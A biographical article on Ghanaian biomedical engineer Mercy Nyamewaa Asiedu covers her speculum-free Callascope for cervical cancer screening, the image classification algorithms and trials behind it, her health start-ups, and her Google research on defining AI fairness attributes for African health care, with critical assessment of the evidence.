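# Mercy Nyamewaa Asiedu: biomedical engineer and health AI researcher

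## Education, posts and awards, from Ghana to Google Research

Mercy Nyamewaa Asiedu is a Ghanaian biomedical engineer and a senior research scientist at Google Research. She became known for the low-cost cervical cancer screening tools she developed as a doctoral student at Duke University in North Carolina. One of them, the Callascope, is a slim camera that images the cervix without a speculum, the instrument that holds the vaginal walls apart during an ordinary examination. At Google she works on artificial intelligence (AI) for health, and much of her research there concerns how well such systems serve people in Africa. She has also co-founded two health ventures, one for cervical screening and one for chronic disease. The Ghanaian actress Mercy Asiedu is a different person.

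### From Kumasi to Duke

Asiedu grew up in a village near Kumasi, Ghana, where her father worked as an agricultural research scientist and her mother worked in information technology. According to *Changemaker*, an October 2021 profile from the University of Rochester, she wanted to be a fashion designer in junior high school but then took the science track at her mother's urging. She finished school at Holy Child in Cape Coast and planned to attend medical school in Ghana.

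The Zawadi Africa Education Fund, which awards scholarships to academically gifted African girls from disadvantaged backgrounds, helped her study in the United States instead. She chose the University of Rochester in New York State, partly because of its biomedical engineering program's ranking, and soon switched from medicine to biomechanics and medical devices. She graduated in 2014 with a degree in biomedical engineering and a minor in business.

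Profiles disagree about who paid for this degree. Lemelson-MIT's *Mercy Asiedu*, which accompanied a prize she won in 2019, credits Zawadi with a full scholarship to Rochester. Asiedu's own biography, which Chris Fourie circulated to African AI researchers before one of her talks (*Seminar*, 2023), also says the Zawadi award covered tuition and expenses. According to the University of Rochester, Zawadi gave her the opportunity to apply to American universities, and Rochester itself offered the Renaissance and Global Merit scholarships that paid all her tuition. Both accounts could be true if Zawadi made her application possible and the university waived the fees. That seems the most likely explanation, since a university should know which of its own scholarships a student held.

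At Duke she joined the laboratory of Nimmi Ramanujam, who leads the university's Center for Global Women's Health Technologies. Asiedu helped design the Pocket colposcope, a pen-sized, low-cost version of the lighted magnifying instrument that clinicians use to check the cervix for signs of cancer. She then invented the Callascope, wrote algorithms to classify the images, and ran clinical studies in Durham, Lima and Accra. She told the center that she had waited more than a year for approval to start the Ghanaian research. She completed her doctorate in 2019, along with a certificate in global health. While at Duke she also founded an association for African graduate students, which arranged mentoring for undergraduates.

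### Her reasons for working on medical devices

Asiedu traces her choice of field to Ghana's health system and to deaths in her family. "People die and we don't even know why," she said in the University of Rochester's profile of her, which mentions two aunts and a grandmother, one of whom died of an illness that doctors never diagnosed.

Asiedu came to see medical equipment as part of the problem. The Computer History Museum in California, which later gave her a prize, listed the faults she had noticed: equipment that did not work, staff who had not learned to operate it, and breakdowns that nobody could repair for lack of spare parts or technicians. At a museum event in October 2021, she said that poorer countries often miss out on medical technology from richer ones, and that the equipment that does arrive is often thrown away because of problems with maintenance, power, internet connections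 and staffing. The museum gave no figures, so the claim rests on her experience rather than a survey of hospitals. Her answer was to design for developing countries from the start, which is why her devices are small and cheap and attach to a phone or tablet.

By 2023 she had extended the argument to AI. Machine learning programs learn to make predictions from examples, called training data. In the abstract that Fourie circulated, Asiedu reasoned that a lack of affordable tools leads to gaps in this data, which can bias the programs. If a clinic cannot afford a scanner, for example, its patients are missing from the training data, and a program that learned from other people's scans may do worse on theirs. On this view, the discarded machine and the biased algorithm are two stages of one problem, which partly explains how an inventor of gynecological instruments came to study fairness in AI.

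### The fellowship at MIT

Asiedu formally changed direction in 2019, when she won a Schmidt Science Fellowship. Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund the program, which requires scientists who have just finished a doctorate to move into a new discipline. She was one of 20 fellows that year, each with a stipend of $100,000. According to Schmidt Science Fellows' *Introduction of 20 Fellows Kicks off Second Year of $25 Million Program*, she planned to develop her machine learning skills and apply them to ultrasound imaging of cancer. She had already built a machine learning classifier at Duke, so the change was smaller than the program's rules might suggest.

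She took the fellowship to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the profiles again differ about her work there. TEDMED's *Mercy Asiedu*, a speaker biography from a medical conference, says she worked with the computer scientist Regina Barzilay on using deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) to assess breast cancer risk. The Computer History Museum described a different project in her second year, on deep learning for low-cost, portable ultrasound, shared between MIT's Jameel Clinic for machine learning in health, Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School. Asiedu's own 2023 biography names two advisers, David Sontag of MIT's Clinical Machine Learning Lab and Anthony Samir of the Center for Ultrasound Research and Translation, and does not mention Barzilay.

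She may have started with Barzilay and changed projects, but the ultrasound work seems to have been with Samir, and accounts that link it to Barzilay probably confuse two projects. The work aimed to improve images from low-powered ultrasound devices. Like her doctoral work, it combined cheaper hardware with software to make up some of the difference in quality. Her biography also lists a second line of research at MIT, on the notes that doctors write after clinic visits.

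### Prizes

The Lemelson-MIT Program, which rewards student inventors, gave Asiedu its $15,000 "Cure it!" graduate prize in 2019 for the Callascope and its accompanying algorithm. She was one of nearly 120 applicants, according to Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *Asiedu Wins Prestigious Lemelson-MIT Student Prize* (2019). Her doctoral research also won her the Velji Emerging Leader in Global Health award and a prize in Cisco's Global Problem Solver Challenge. The Computer History Museum lists both without a year or a sum, but she had received them by her second year at MIT.

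In April 2021 the museum awarded its first Patrick J. McGovern Tech for Humanity Changemaker prize to Asiedu and Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford. Eighty people had applied, and each winner received $50,000 (*2021 Patrick J. McGovern Tech for Humanity Prize Winners*, 2021). Asiedu split her prize money between her two ventures.

### Calla Health

Calla Health exists to bring the Duke screening devices to market. Ramanujam's group first partnered with 3rd Stone Design, a product development firm, and the partnership led to a start-up, Athoria, to license and sell the Callascope. Meanwhile, Asiedu was setting up her own company, Calla Health Technologies, to hold the intellectual property. Lemelson-MIT's *Callascope imaging device for cervical cancer diagnosis* (2020) describes the business plan. In low- and middle-income countries (the World Bank's categories below high-income,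 which include nearly all of Africa), she wanted to sell directly to health ministries and charities. In rich countries, the customers would be clinics that wanted to reach rural patients. The company would earn money from the devices and from software subscriptions.

By 2021 the venture was operating as the Calla Health Foundation, with Asiedu as co-founder and chief technology officer. Her share of the McGovern prize was to pay for building diagnostic algorithms into a new mobile app and for validation studies in Durham, Peru and Kenya. According to TEDMED's biography, she was going to join the foundation full time after the fellowship, but she went to Google instead. In February 2023 she still listed her Calla post alongside her Google one. She had left the Calla post by July 2025, when the Center for Global Women's Health Technologies' *Calla Health Foundation Awarded NIH Small Business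 Innovation Research Grant* (2025) named Brian Crouch as chief technology officer and Marlee Krieger as chief executive.

The foundation is still active, and one of its two devices is in use. The Pocket colposcope, which Asiedu helped to refine, has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. The Calla Health Foundation's *Reimagining the Gynecological Exam* reports more than 150 of them deployed, and more than 10,000 participants in studies across at least 11 countries. The Callascope, which she invented, remains in development some seven years after it won her the Lemelson-MIT prize. The 2025 grant, a first-phase award from the US National Institutes of Health, is meant to bring the foundation closer to a fully functional version that could identify which women need further care after testing positive for human papillomavirus (the virus behind most cervical cancer). The center's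 *Removing the Screening Barrier*, an April post apparently from 2026, says the device still needs further validation and regulatory steps before women can use it outside the clinic.

### GAPhealth

Asiedu co-founded the second venture, GAPhealth (Global AI-Powered Health Technologies), with Bintou Kaira, a chemical engineer from the Gambia, after both had watched their mothers struggle with diabetes. They began work in 2019, had a proof of concept in 2020 and registered the company in 2021, according to *GAPhealth*, an application to MIT Solve, an MIT program that supports social ventures.

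Their product is a pair of linked phone apps. Patients use one to keep their appointments, medicines, immunizations and laboratory results, and they decide what to share. Doctors, nurses and community health workers join the other by uploading their credentials, and can then consult patients by text message, phone or video call. After a consultation, the provider's notes and prescriptions go straight to the patient's phone. The founders offered the apps as a substitute for hospital record systems, which need costly installation, steady electricity and trained staff.

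Patients could keep their records for free if they let the company use their data with names removed. Clinics would pay $2,000 a year for up to five providers. The data mattered as much as the fees because the founders wanted to study how diabetes develops in sub-Saharan Africa, where few patients have electronic records, and to train algorithms to give personal recommendations. The early MIT Solve application, *Global AI-Powered Health Technologies (GAPhealth)*, still listed adding machine learning as a goal for the coming year, despite the "AI-Powered" in the name.

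At that stage the company was running a pilot at one clinic in Ghana, with 70 patients and 23 providers on the app. IFundWomen's *Improve Chronic Healthcare Access in Africa*, a fundraising page, set the full launch for the third quarter of 2022. A later application reported 1,000 active patients and 56 providers. By then the founders had added a text-menu version for basic phones and were proposing to use the platform for young people's sexual and reproductive health as well. MIT Solve's *GAPhealth App* mentions grants and awards from organizations including UNICEF's Startup Lab, and fees from Ahomka, a Ghanaian health network that was using the app for hypertension research.

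GAPhealth's current size is uncertain. VC4A's *GAPhealth Technologies Inc. Digital Health, Simplified*, an investor listing still online in July 2026, reports 426 patients, 134 providers and two hospitals. That is fewer than half the patients in the later applications and more than twice the providers. All the figures come from the company and are undated, so they cannot show whether it has grown or shrunk. They suggest a small business with users in two countries, well short of the 5 to 10 percent of Africa's home healthcare market that the founders once hoped to capture. Asiedu described herself as co-chief executive in February 2023, but it is unclear whether she still runs the company day to day.

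### The move to Google

Asiedu joined Google between October 2021, when the University of Rochester described her as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, and 7 February 2023, when Fourie's notice listed her as a research scientist in Responsible AI at Google Research. She probably joined in 2022. The IFundWomen page still lists her at MIT. It was written before a launch planned for the third quarter of 2022, but it could date from any time in the preceding months.

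In her biography from that February, she described her interest at Google as "democratizing AI in health". She has since risen to senior research scientist, and her Google Research staff page, *Mercy Nyamewaa Asiedu*, still listed that title in October 2026. There she describes her field as machine learning and large language models for health. Large language models are machine learning systems that learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Her publications at Google include work on fairness in African health care, test questions for medical AI, and pregnancy and childbirth.

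She has kept up her ties with researchers in Africa. In December 2025, she and her colleague Sekou Remy wrote a post on Google's research blog about a health data science "ideathon" that Google had sponsored across the continent. The post appears in Google Health's *Health research publications*.

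## Doctoral work at Duke on cervical cancer screening

Cervical cancer develops slowly enough for clinicians to prevent most of it. Skerrett, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Multicontrast Pocket Colposcopy Cervical Cancer Diagnostic Algorithm for Referral Populations*, put the time from infection with a dangerous strain of human papillomavirus (HPV) to cancer at 5 to 20 years. During that time, abnormal patches called precancers form on the cervix (the neck of the womb), and a clinician who finds them can remove or destroy them. Rich countries look for them with the Pap smear, in which a laboratory examines cells from the cervix. A woman with an abnormal smear then has a colposcopy, in which a clinician examines the cervix and takes a small tissue sample (a biopsy) from anything suspicious. This process requires laboratories, pathologists and repeat visits, which are hard to provide in the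 countries where most of the deaths occur.

### Screening by eye, and why women stay away

The usual substitute is visual inspection with acetic acid, or VIA. A nurse opens the vagina with a speculum and dabs the cervix with dilute acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. The acid makes proteins in the cell nuclei clump. Precancerous cells have more of these proteins, so they turn white while healthy tissue stays pink. The nurse, often using a headlamp, looks for a sharp-edged white patch and can sometimes treat it at the same visit. Some clinics add Lugol's iodine, which turns healthy cells brown and leaves abnormal ones yellow.

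VIA is cheap, but Lam, Mueller and colleagues (2018) point out in *An integrated strategy for improving contrast, durability, and portability* that it raises many false alarms, examiners often disagree, and it leaves no picture for anyone to check. A colposcope would help with some of this, but one costs $10,000 to $20,000, according to Lam, Krieger and colleagues (2015) in *Design of a Novel Low Cost Point of Care Tampon (POCkeT) Colposcope*. HPV tests are spreading, but someone still has to look at the cervix because fewer than half of the women who test positive have disease that needs treatment, according to Skerrett and colleagues.

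In *A novel speculum-free imaging strategy*, Asiedu, Agudogo and colleagues (2020) write that women stay away from cervical cancer screening because of fear, pain, embarrassment, the cost of the visit, the journey, and time lost from work or childcare. They attribute much of the fear to the speculum. They cite a survey of 354 Tanzanian women whose main concerns included pain from the speculum, embarrassment and the clinician's gender. Transgender men who still have a cervix also report mistreatment and refusals. Many people know little about this part of the body. In an American survey of 7,500 women, 64 percent could not identify a picture of the cervix.

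### A camera inside the body

Ramanujam's laboratory had developed a cheaper colposcope before Asiedu published her own designs. An ordinary colposcope stands about 30 centimeters from the cervix, so it needs expensive optics and a speculum that holds the vaginal walls apart along the whole canal to give a clear line of sight. For the Pocket colposcope, the group mounted a small consumer-grade camera and a ring of lights on a slim probe and placed it 3 to 4 centimeters from the cervix. Cheap parts are good enough at this range, and Lam and colleagues priced their 2015 prototype at $300.

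Asiedu was not an author of that paper, but she co-authored a study three years later in which Lam and colleagues tested two improved versions of the device. An expert's diagnoses from the new devices' pictures matched those from a standard colposcope in 75 percent of patients.

Clinicians still insert the Pocket colposcope through a speculum, though. Asiedu's own contribution was to use another consequence of moving the camera inside the body. Nobody needs to see down the canal anymore, so its walls can stay closed around the probe, and only the short space in front of the lens has to be clear.

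In *Design and preliminary analysis of a vaginal inserter* (2017), Asiedu, Agudogo and colleagues tried three ways of clearing that space: a miniature speculum on the end of a probe, a silicone cup that unfolds like a menstrual cup, and a plain tube with a funnel-shaped end. They tested each in a synthetic vagina suspended in gel, which pressed on the walls as a body would. The miniature speculum gave a worse view than a full-sized one. The silicone cup gave the best view but was awkward to insert and remove. The tube was simple and worked well until the team tilted the model's uterus, as it is in about a fifth of women.

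A tilted cervix does not face the camera squarely. To correct for this, Asiedu slanted the funnel's edge so that one side is longer than the other, like a calla lily. The user slides the tube in until the cervix appears on a phone screen, then rotates the tube. The longer lip pushes against the cervix and turns it until its opening, the os, is near the middle of the picture. When the model uterus was tilted sideways, this curved tip exposed 97 percent of the cervix, compared with 67 percent for the speculum and 59 percent for the flat-ended tube. It had no real advantage over the speculum when the uterus was tilted backward or lay straight.

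### The 2017 pilot

Fifteen healthy volunteers then inserted the device themselves, with a doctor advising them if they could not find the cervix. The paper's two main results, each based on fewer than 15 women, were that 83 percent of patients had an adequate view and 92.3 percent preferred the inserter to the speculum.

The team obtained images from 12 volunteers, six with each type of tip. The curved tip gave an adequate view in five of six women (the 83 percent figure), and the flat tip in two of six. The 92.3 percent figure is 12 of the 13 women who had previously had a speculum examination. The results were a reasonable basis for choosing the curved tip and continuing, but one more failure would have cut the 83 percent to 67. The volunteers were also a favorable group, since 13 were under 30 and only one had given birth vaginally.

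### The trial in Accra and Durham

For the next study, Asiedu's team replaced the off-the-shelf camera with a custom one about 9 millimeters wide and added a narrow channel in the inserter for spraying acetic acid or iodine. Together, the camera and inserter are called the Callascope. A phone, tablet or laptop powers the camera and displays the image, and the clinician throws the inserter away after each patient.

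Two nurses in Accra and a gynecologist in Durham used the Callascope on 53 women, 25 at the Greater Accra Regional Hospital and 28 at Duke's medical center. Each woman had a speculum examination, then a Callascope examination about two minutes later. The clinicians used the Callascope's camera both times, passing it through the speculum in the first examination, so the trial compared the inserter with the speculum. The women reported significantly less pain with the Callascope at both hospitals, and about 85 percent in Durham and 75 percent in Accra preferred it.

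The Callascope showed less of the cervix than the speculum did. Asiedu and colleagues gave each image one point if it showed the os and one for each visible quarter of the cervix, for a maximum of five. The Callascope averaged 3.89 in Durham and 3.67 in Accra, compared with 4.82 and 4.95 for the speculum. In Durham, the Callascope showed the os in 22 of the 28 women. The paper's percentages imply that it showed all four quarters in 14 of them, assuming at least one quarter was visible in every woman.

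The authors call the two methods "comparable" and report no statistically significant difference in average score, but "comparable" overstates the Callascope's performance. Clinicians using it saw the os in 79 percent of women in Durham and 80 percent in Accra, compared with 96 and 100 percent with the speculum. They saw all four quarters in only 50 percent in Durham and 44 percent in Accra, and a precancer can lie in the part they missed. With so few women, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the methods are equivalent. The abstract reports successful visualization in 44 of 53 women, or 83 percent, but does not define success, and 44 matches neither the count for the os (42) nor the count for at least two quarters (46).

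Most of the failures happened because the inserter was too short to reach the cervix in some heavier women, or because its opening was too narrow for the larger cervix of some women who had given birth several times or recently. The authors proposed making the inserter in several sizes, as manufacturers do with speculums.

A separate group of 22 women tried to photograph their own cervix, and 21 succeeded: all 10 in Accra and 11 of 12 in Durham. Their success rate isn't directly comparable with the clinicians' because success here meant only that a nurse recognized the cervix in the image, with no score for how much of it was visible. The women in this group were also lighter on average, and 15 of the 22 had never given birth vaginally. In Accra, a nurse stayed in the room and gave instructions. The Durham women worked alone in a private room after watching a video, so their result better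 indicates what women could do unaided.

Dotson, Cuenca and colleagues (2021) later tried the device in a harder setting for *Acceptability and Feasibility of Callascope Self-Imaging of the Cervix*, which Asiedu did not co-author. Fifteen community health volunteers in Ventanilla, Peru, took it home for up to three days. All 15 found it more comfortable than a speculum, but only six took at least one good picture. An obstetrician judged the pictures on focus and centering as well as on whether they showed the cervix, which probably partly explains the low number. Several women said they could not find the cervix or were unsure they had found it.

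The evidence for the Callascope's comfort is strong, but the evidence for its view of the cervix is weaker. It is also somewhat uncertain how much comfort affects attendance. Before they saw the Callascope, 23 of the 25 women in the Accra clinician group and 17 of the 28 in Durham called the speculum a small barrier to screening or none at all. In the 2017 pilot, more volunteers put accurate assessment of risk and cost among their top three concerns than comfort. These findings do not refute Asiedu's argument, because women who avoid the speculum are unlikely to join a study at a gynecology clinic. But none of these trials measured whether more women come for screening when there is no speculum.

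The 2020 trial did not test whether clinicians can diagnose disease with the Callascope, which is the main gap in the evidence. The authors acknowledge this, along with the small sample, the lack of randomization and the use of only three clinicians. The spray worked well on a printed grid, but when they tried iodine on five volunteers, the liquid pooled even at one milliliter, and they stopped. This is a serious problem for a screening device because VIA depends on coating the cervix with fluid and then seeing it clearly.

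### Teaching a computer to read the images

Even a good picture needs an expert to interpret it, and such experts are rare in the places that rely on VIA. Asiedu therefore developed a program to classify images from the Pocket colposcope. The results appeared online as *Development of Algorithms for Automated Detection of Cervical Pre-Cancers* (2018) and in print in August 2019. *Methods for Automated Detection of Cervical Pre-Cancers* (Asiedu, Ramanujam and Sapiro, 2021), a Duke patent application, explains the method in detail.

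The images came from 200 patients at a clinic in Lima, where staff had photographed each cervix after acetic acid and again after iodine. The team discarded 66 patients, mostly because images were blurred, missing or taken at the wrong distance, and kept 134. The program first removes glare and picks out the most textured region of the cervix. It then turns that region into a list of numbers:

- Four numbers describe texture, such as how sharply neighboring pixels differ, because acetic acid brings out a mosaic pattern in abnormal tissue.
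- Sixty-five describe color. They are five statistics, including the average, for each of 13 color channels.
- Iodine images have one more, the share of the cervix that is stained yellow.

A selection step keeps the few numbers that work best together and passes them to a support vector machine, a classifier that treats each image as a point in space and looks for the boundary that best separates diseased from healthy. The team didn't use deep learning because it would have needed far more images, and because they wanted features that a doctor could understand. In one version, the program judges the acetic acid image first, with a low threshold so that it misses few cases. It then checks the iodine image of every woman it has flagged, to remove false alarms.

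Of the 134 patients, 64 had precancer or cancer and 70 did not. This version of the program flagged 52 of the 64 (a sensitivity of 81.3 percent) and cleared 55 of the 70 (a specificity of 78.6 percent). Three expert physicians who judged the same images averaged 77 percent sensitivity and 51 percent specificity, or roughly 49 of the 64 and 36 of the 70. The program's advantage was therefore almost entirely in raising fewer false alarms, 15 against the physicians' average of about 34.

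False alarms matter more when disease is rare. If 10 women in 1,000 had precancer, a test with these rates would find 8 of them and wrongly flag about 212 healthy women. The test makes more sense as a follow-up for women with a positive HPV test or Pap smear.

### Does the program beat the experts?

The patent application, published in December 2021, claims that the combined method "outperforms physicians". The method did outperform the average of these three physicians on these images, but the claim is overstated if applied to experts in general.

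The physicians had only still photographs and no patient history, which is not how they normally work. One of them had a sensitivity of 88.9 percent, higher than the program's. The application cites field studies of iodine inspection in India and Tanzania in which the examiners' specificity ranged from 83.6 to 97.6 percent, also above the program's. Those studies, however, covered ordinary screening, with fewer borderline cases. Of the 70 "healthy" results, 26 were based on a colposcopist's opinion, because the clinic did not biopsy women who looked normal.

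The testing method probably also overstated the program's accuracy. The team trained it on four-fifths of the patients and tested it on the rest, rotating until every patient had been tested, but they had used the same 134 patients to choose the features. Xue, Ng and Qiao (2020), in *The challenges of colposcopy for cervical cancer screening in LMICs*, reviewed this program and five others and judged that small training sets and a lack of outside validation prevented general conclusions. When Asiedu and her co-inventors later used 284 acetic acid images from four countries, they claimed only that the method was "on par" with physicians.

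Skerrett and colleagues, including Asiedu, switched to deep learning in 2022. They used image pairs from 880 patient visits in six countries. They replaced iodine, which many clinics lack, with green light, which makes blood vessels stand out. They also had the program give more weight to the diseased cases, which were a minority. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

| Reader | Test images from | Counted as disease | Sensitivity | Specificity |
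|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asiedu's 2019 program | 134 patients | Any precancer or cancer | 81.3% | 78.6% |
| Three experts, on average | The same 134 patients | Any precancer or cancer | 77% | 51% |
| Skerrett and colleagues | 124 visits | High-grade precancer or cancer | 75% | 88% |

The newer program had lower sensitivity and higher specificity, but the two studies' results aren't directly comparable because the programs had different tasks. The newer one counted mild precancers, which often disappear without treatment, as negative, whereas 41 of the 64 positives in the 2019 study were mild. Its test was more trustworthy because the team kept the 124 image pairs out of training. Only about 20 of them showed disease, though, so each additional miss would lower the sensitivity by about five points. None came from women referred after a positive HPV test, the group the team most wants to help.

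### The devices and algorithms in 2025 and 2026

The Pocket colposcope has progressed furthest. It received US clearance in 2018, according to Duke Ob/Gyn's *Global Health Collaborations Address Cervical Cancer Screening Barriers*. In 2023, three hospitals in Siaya County, Kenya, added it to screening programs run by nurses, who had a few hours of training (*Feasibility of incorporating the Pocket colposcope into nurse-led cervical cancer screening programs*). The Callascope is still in development and now has a sharper camera and a softer silicone tip, which the women in Ventanilla had asked for.

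Ramanujam's group has built another algorithm, CARE (Colposcopy Automated Risk Evaluation), which gives a confidence score with each risk estimate. *A Pocket-Sized Diagnostic with Global Reach*, an undated Duke University School of Medicine article, says the team is still integrating AI into the device's clinical workflow. The hope is that a clinic with no pathologist could diagnose and treat a woman in one visit.

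Other groups are working on the same problems. *A Patient-Centered Digitally Enabled Smart Speculum for Cervical Cancer Screening in Cameroon* (Fai, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesigned speculum that still parts the vaginal walls but has a camera inside. In a study of 81 women, it hurt less than an ordinary speculum and showed the whole os in 99 percent of cases, compared with 74 percent for the ordinary one. The comparison was uneven because examiners sketched what they saw through the ordinary speculum but photographed the view through the new one. Still, the results suggest that the examination can be made more comfortable without a worse view of the cervix, which the Callascope had not achieved by 2020.

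Fai and colleagues also cite a study of automated image reading in five African countries. Inspection by eye detected 36.6 percent of precancers, the software detected 60.1 percent, and the two together detected 71.8 percent. All three rates are below the 77 percent that Asiedu's three experts averaged on photographs from Lima. The studies are not directly comparable, but the low rate for inspection by eye supports her view that clinics without experts need help interpreting what they see.

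## Her case for defining fairness in health AI by African conditions

Asiedu's first screening program was trained only on images taken in Lima, but the cervix can look different when a woman also has HIV or inflammation. After moving to Google, she began studying the wider problem of how to tell whether medical AI works worse for some people than for others, and which groups to check.

Asiedu developed her case with Awa Dieng, another Google researcher and joint lead author of both main papers. *Globalizing Fairness Attributes in Machine Learning* (2023) sets out the argument. Their co-authors were Abigail Oppong of Ghana NLP, Maria Nagawa of Duke, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Google, and Katherine Heller of Google. In *The Case for Globalizing Fairness* (2024), the same six researchers and four others developed the argument further and asked experts and members of the public what they thought.

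The authors distinguish fairness attributes from axes of disparity. An axis of disparity is any factor that produces unequal results, from the choice of which disease to work on to the way clinics use the finished tool. Fairness attributes are the axes that concern the data and the model itself. They are historical, demographic or social properties, such as religion, age or income, along which an AI tool may serve people unequally. The authors apply the distinction loosely. For example, they call colonial history a fairness attribute but want developers to consider it at every stage, which fits their definition of an axis better.

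### The argument

Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Research on fairness in machine learning grew out of Western, mostly American, ideas of discrimination.
2. African clinics use models that developers in rich countries built with data from rich countries.
3. The divisions between people that matter for health in Africa differ from those that matter in the United States.
4. Developers should therefore choose the attributes afresh for African conditions.

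American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a trait such as race, and disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more. Popular mathematical tests of fairness grew out of these ideas. Demographic parity requires a program to flag the same share of people in every group. Equality of opportunity requires it to catch the same share of true cases in every group, so a cervical screening program would fail if it found 90 percent of precancers in one group and 60 percent in another. Neither test specifies which groups to compare, and researchers usually chose the categories that American law protects, such as race and gender.

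Independent evidence supports this part of the argument. In *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (2025), Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. They found that 67 percent compared patients by sex and 64 percent by race or ethnicity, while none examined disability or patients with limited English.

African developers often depend on foreign models because they lack local data. Most hospitals on the continent keep records on paper, scanners are scarce outside cities, and African samples make up about 1 percent of databases of genes and other biological molecules. A common workaround is to train a foreign model a little further on local examples. Asiedu and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model that was fair where its developers built it may not be fair in a new place. The mix of patients and diseases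 changes, and even the same disease can look different on dark skin or when patients reach a doctor later.

They use the phrase "algorithmic colonialism" for the risk that imported systems will deepen the imbalance of power between rich and poor countries. They also think wider internet access and knowledge of machine learning could let African researchers build tools for local needs.

Unfair health AI could affect more people now than it could then. Gavi's article *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (November 2026) describes a South African program that had used AI-assisted chest X-rays to screen more than 450,000 people for tuberculosis. It also notes that most genomic research still relies on people of European ancestry, so predictions of disease risk can be less accurate for Africans.

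### Race, ethnicity, language and skin tone

Race is the clearest test of the third step. In the United States, racial categories reflect slavery and the inequalities that followed it. About 80 percent of Africans are Black, but most identify by nationality or ethnicity, and health questionnaires in Africa don't usually ask about race. A developer who finds that a model works equally well for Black and white Americans has learned little about whether it works equally well for two ethnic groups in Nigeria. Asiedu and her coauthors make exceptions for places such as South Africa, where racial divisions remain important.

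Still, African experts in the 2024 survey ranked race among the five attributes most likely to affect how well AI performs. For *Nteasee*, a companion study of trust in health AI, Asiedu, Haykel and colleagues (2024) asked clinicians about a hypothetical foreign diagnostic tool with three flaws: it needed past health records, its developers had trained it on images from a different device, and it performed worse for African Americans. Nine clinicians said the last flaw would most affect their decision, and most of the nine considered their patients genetically similar to African Americans. So although race is a poor way to divide patients within most African countries, African doctors can still learn something useful from a model's performance on Black patients abroad.

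Ethnicity matters more within countries, where access to health care can follow ethnic lines. Africa has more than 3,000 ethnic groups and more genetic diversity than any other continent. A model trained mostly on the dominant group's records may serve the others badly, but no developer can check a model on every group. Asiedu and her colleagues also class ethnicity as sensitive and note that health systems have not usually recorded it, so someone would have to start collecting the data. They advise letting researchers, policymakers and others in each place decide which groups to compare.

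The effect of language is easier to test. Africans speak more than 2,000 languages, but schools and professional workplaces tend to use English, French, Arabic or Portuguese. Software that turns a doctor's speech into notes may make mistakes with local accents or pidgin, and a developer can measure the errors by testing it on recordings. Countries where English is an official language also have an advantage because so much technology is in English.

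Measured errors support the concern about skin tone. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, are less accurate on darker skin, and programs trained on pictures of light skin can miss disease on dark skin. These errors are a good reason to check a model before using it in Africa, but they are weaker evidence that Western fairness research has overlooked the attributes that matter, because Western researchers had already studied bias by skin tone.

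The 2024 list has 16 axes. Four describe countries: colonial history, national income, country of origin or residence, and official language. The other 12 describe individuals, and a Western list would include many of them, such as age, gender, religion and disability. The argument therefore supports rechecking the list in each place more than replacing it. Asiedu and colleagues similarly recommend either new attributes or old ones redefined for local conditions.

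Others had already made this case for India. In 2021 Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues studied which groups AI might harm there, and in 2022 Shaily Bhatt and colleagues identified caste and region as divisions that language software should take into account. Asiedu and Dieng describe their own work as building on both studies. They added a list for Africa, an account of how it applies to each kind of health data, and a survey of public opinion.

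The main weakness is that they did not measure how any model performs for different groups in Africa. They based the list on published research about unequal health care and on findings about particular devices and programs. In 2023 they left testing models to future work, and Asiedu has since helped build question sets for such tests.

### Asking experts and the public

For the 2024 paper, the team asked 57 experts to rate how likely each attribute was to make a health AI tool perform differently for groups of people in Africa. They then interviewed 28 of them by video about colonialism. The abstract gives 30, but the reported answers add up to 28. The experts came from fields such as machine learning, public health and policy, and the team excluded anyone affiliated with Google. In November 2023, a survey company also questioned 672 members of the public online: 125 each in Ghana, Kenya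 and Rwanda, 169 in Nigeria and 128 in South Africa.

Between 52 and 90 percent of the experts thought each attribute was very or extremely likely to affect performance. They rated literacy and education, national income, language, rural or urban location, and race highest. Most members of the public, by contrast, expected an AI tool to work as well for them as for anyone else, and 18 to 36 percent expected a difference, depending on the attribute. Colonial history was the attribute they most often thought would make a tool perform worse for them.

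The two groups answered different questions, although the paper describes their answers as conflicting. The experts rated the effect on groups of people in Africa, while the public rated the effect on themselves. A graduate in Nairobi could reasonably expect a chatbot to work well for her and badly for a farmer who cannot read.

She would also have been typical of the sample. Participants needed a high school education, very good English and some familiarity with AI. About 70 percent had a university degree, and more than half had already used AI. The authors acknowledge that this left out many of the people most at risk, such as those who live in rural areas or cannot read well. They thought the technical questions made these requirements necessary, and propose future surveys in other languages and by speech.

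### The problem with a fixed list

Both groups rated a list that the researchers had already drawn up, so their answers could not reveal much about what the list had missed. Mahamadou and colleagues argue more broadly that choosing patient groups in advance assumes developers already know who is at risk. They cite a breast cancer program that worked equally well across race, ethnicity and age but worse for women with certain kinds of scans and tumors. They also interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three tools at Stanford's hospitals and found that the risks varied with the tool. A program meant to reduce unnecessary blood tests, for instance, might go wrong for patients on dialysis, whose results fluctuate.

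They criticize the field in general, and they cite Asiedu's 2023 paper favorably as an example of choosing attributes for local conditions. That paper also included a category for health conditions, genetics and late diagnosis, which overlaps with some of their points. Still, their objection applies to any standard list, including Asiedu's.

Asiedu and her co-authors concede that starting from a list might have kept them from finding new axes, but reply that no others emerged as significant themes. In their appendix, a policymaker in Malawi, asked who might be badly served, named people with albinism, pregnant women, people with mental illness, refugees and prisoners, among others. Most of these groups are not on the list. One person's answer is not a theme, but it makes the reply less reassuring, because it shows that an open question can turn up groups the list leaves out.

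### Does colonial history affect AI?

Asiedu and her co-authors include colonial history because they think most fairness research is too narrow. Such research examines how a tool distributes benefits and burdens, and they suggest that in former colonies the legacy of colonial rule may matter as well. Colonial history is an odd fairness attribute because nearly everyone in a given African country shares the same colonial past, so a developer cannot use it to compare a model's error rates between patients there. It is more useful as a reason to ask who chose the problem and who controls the data.

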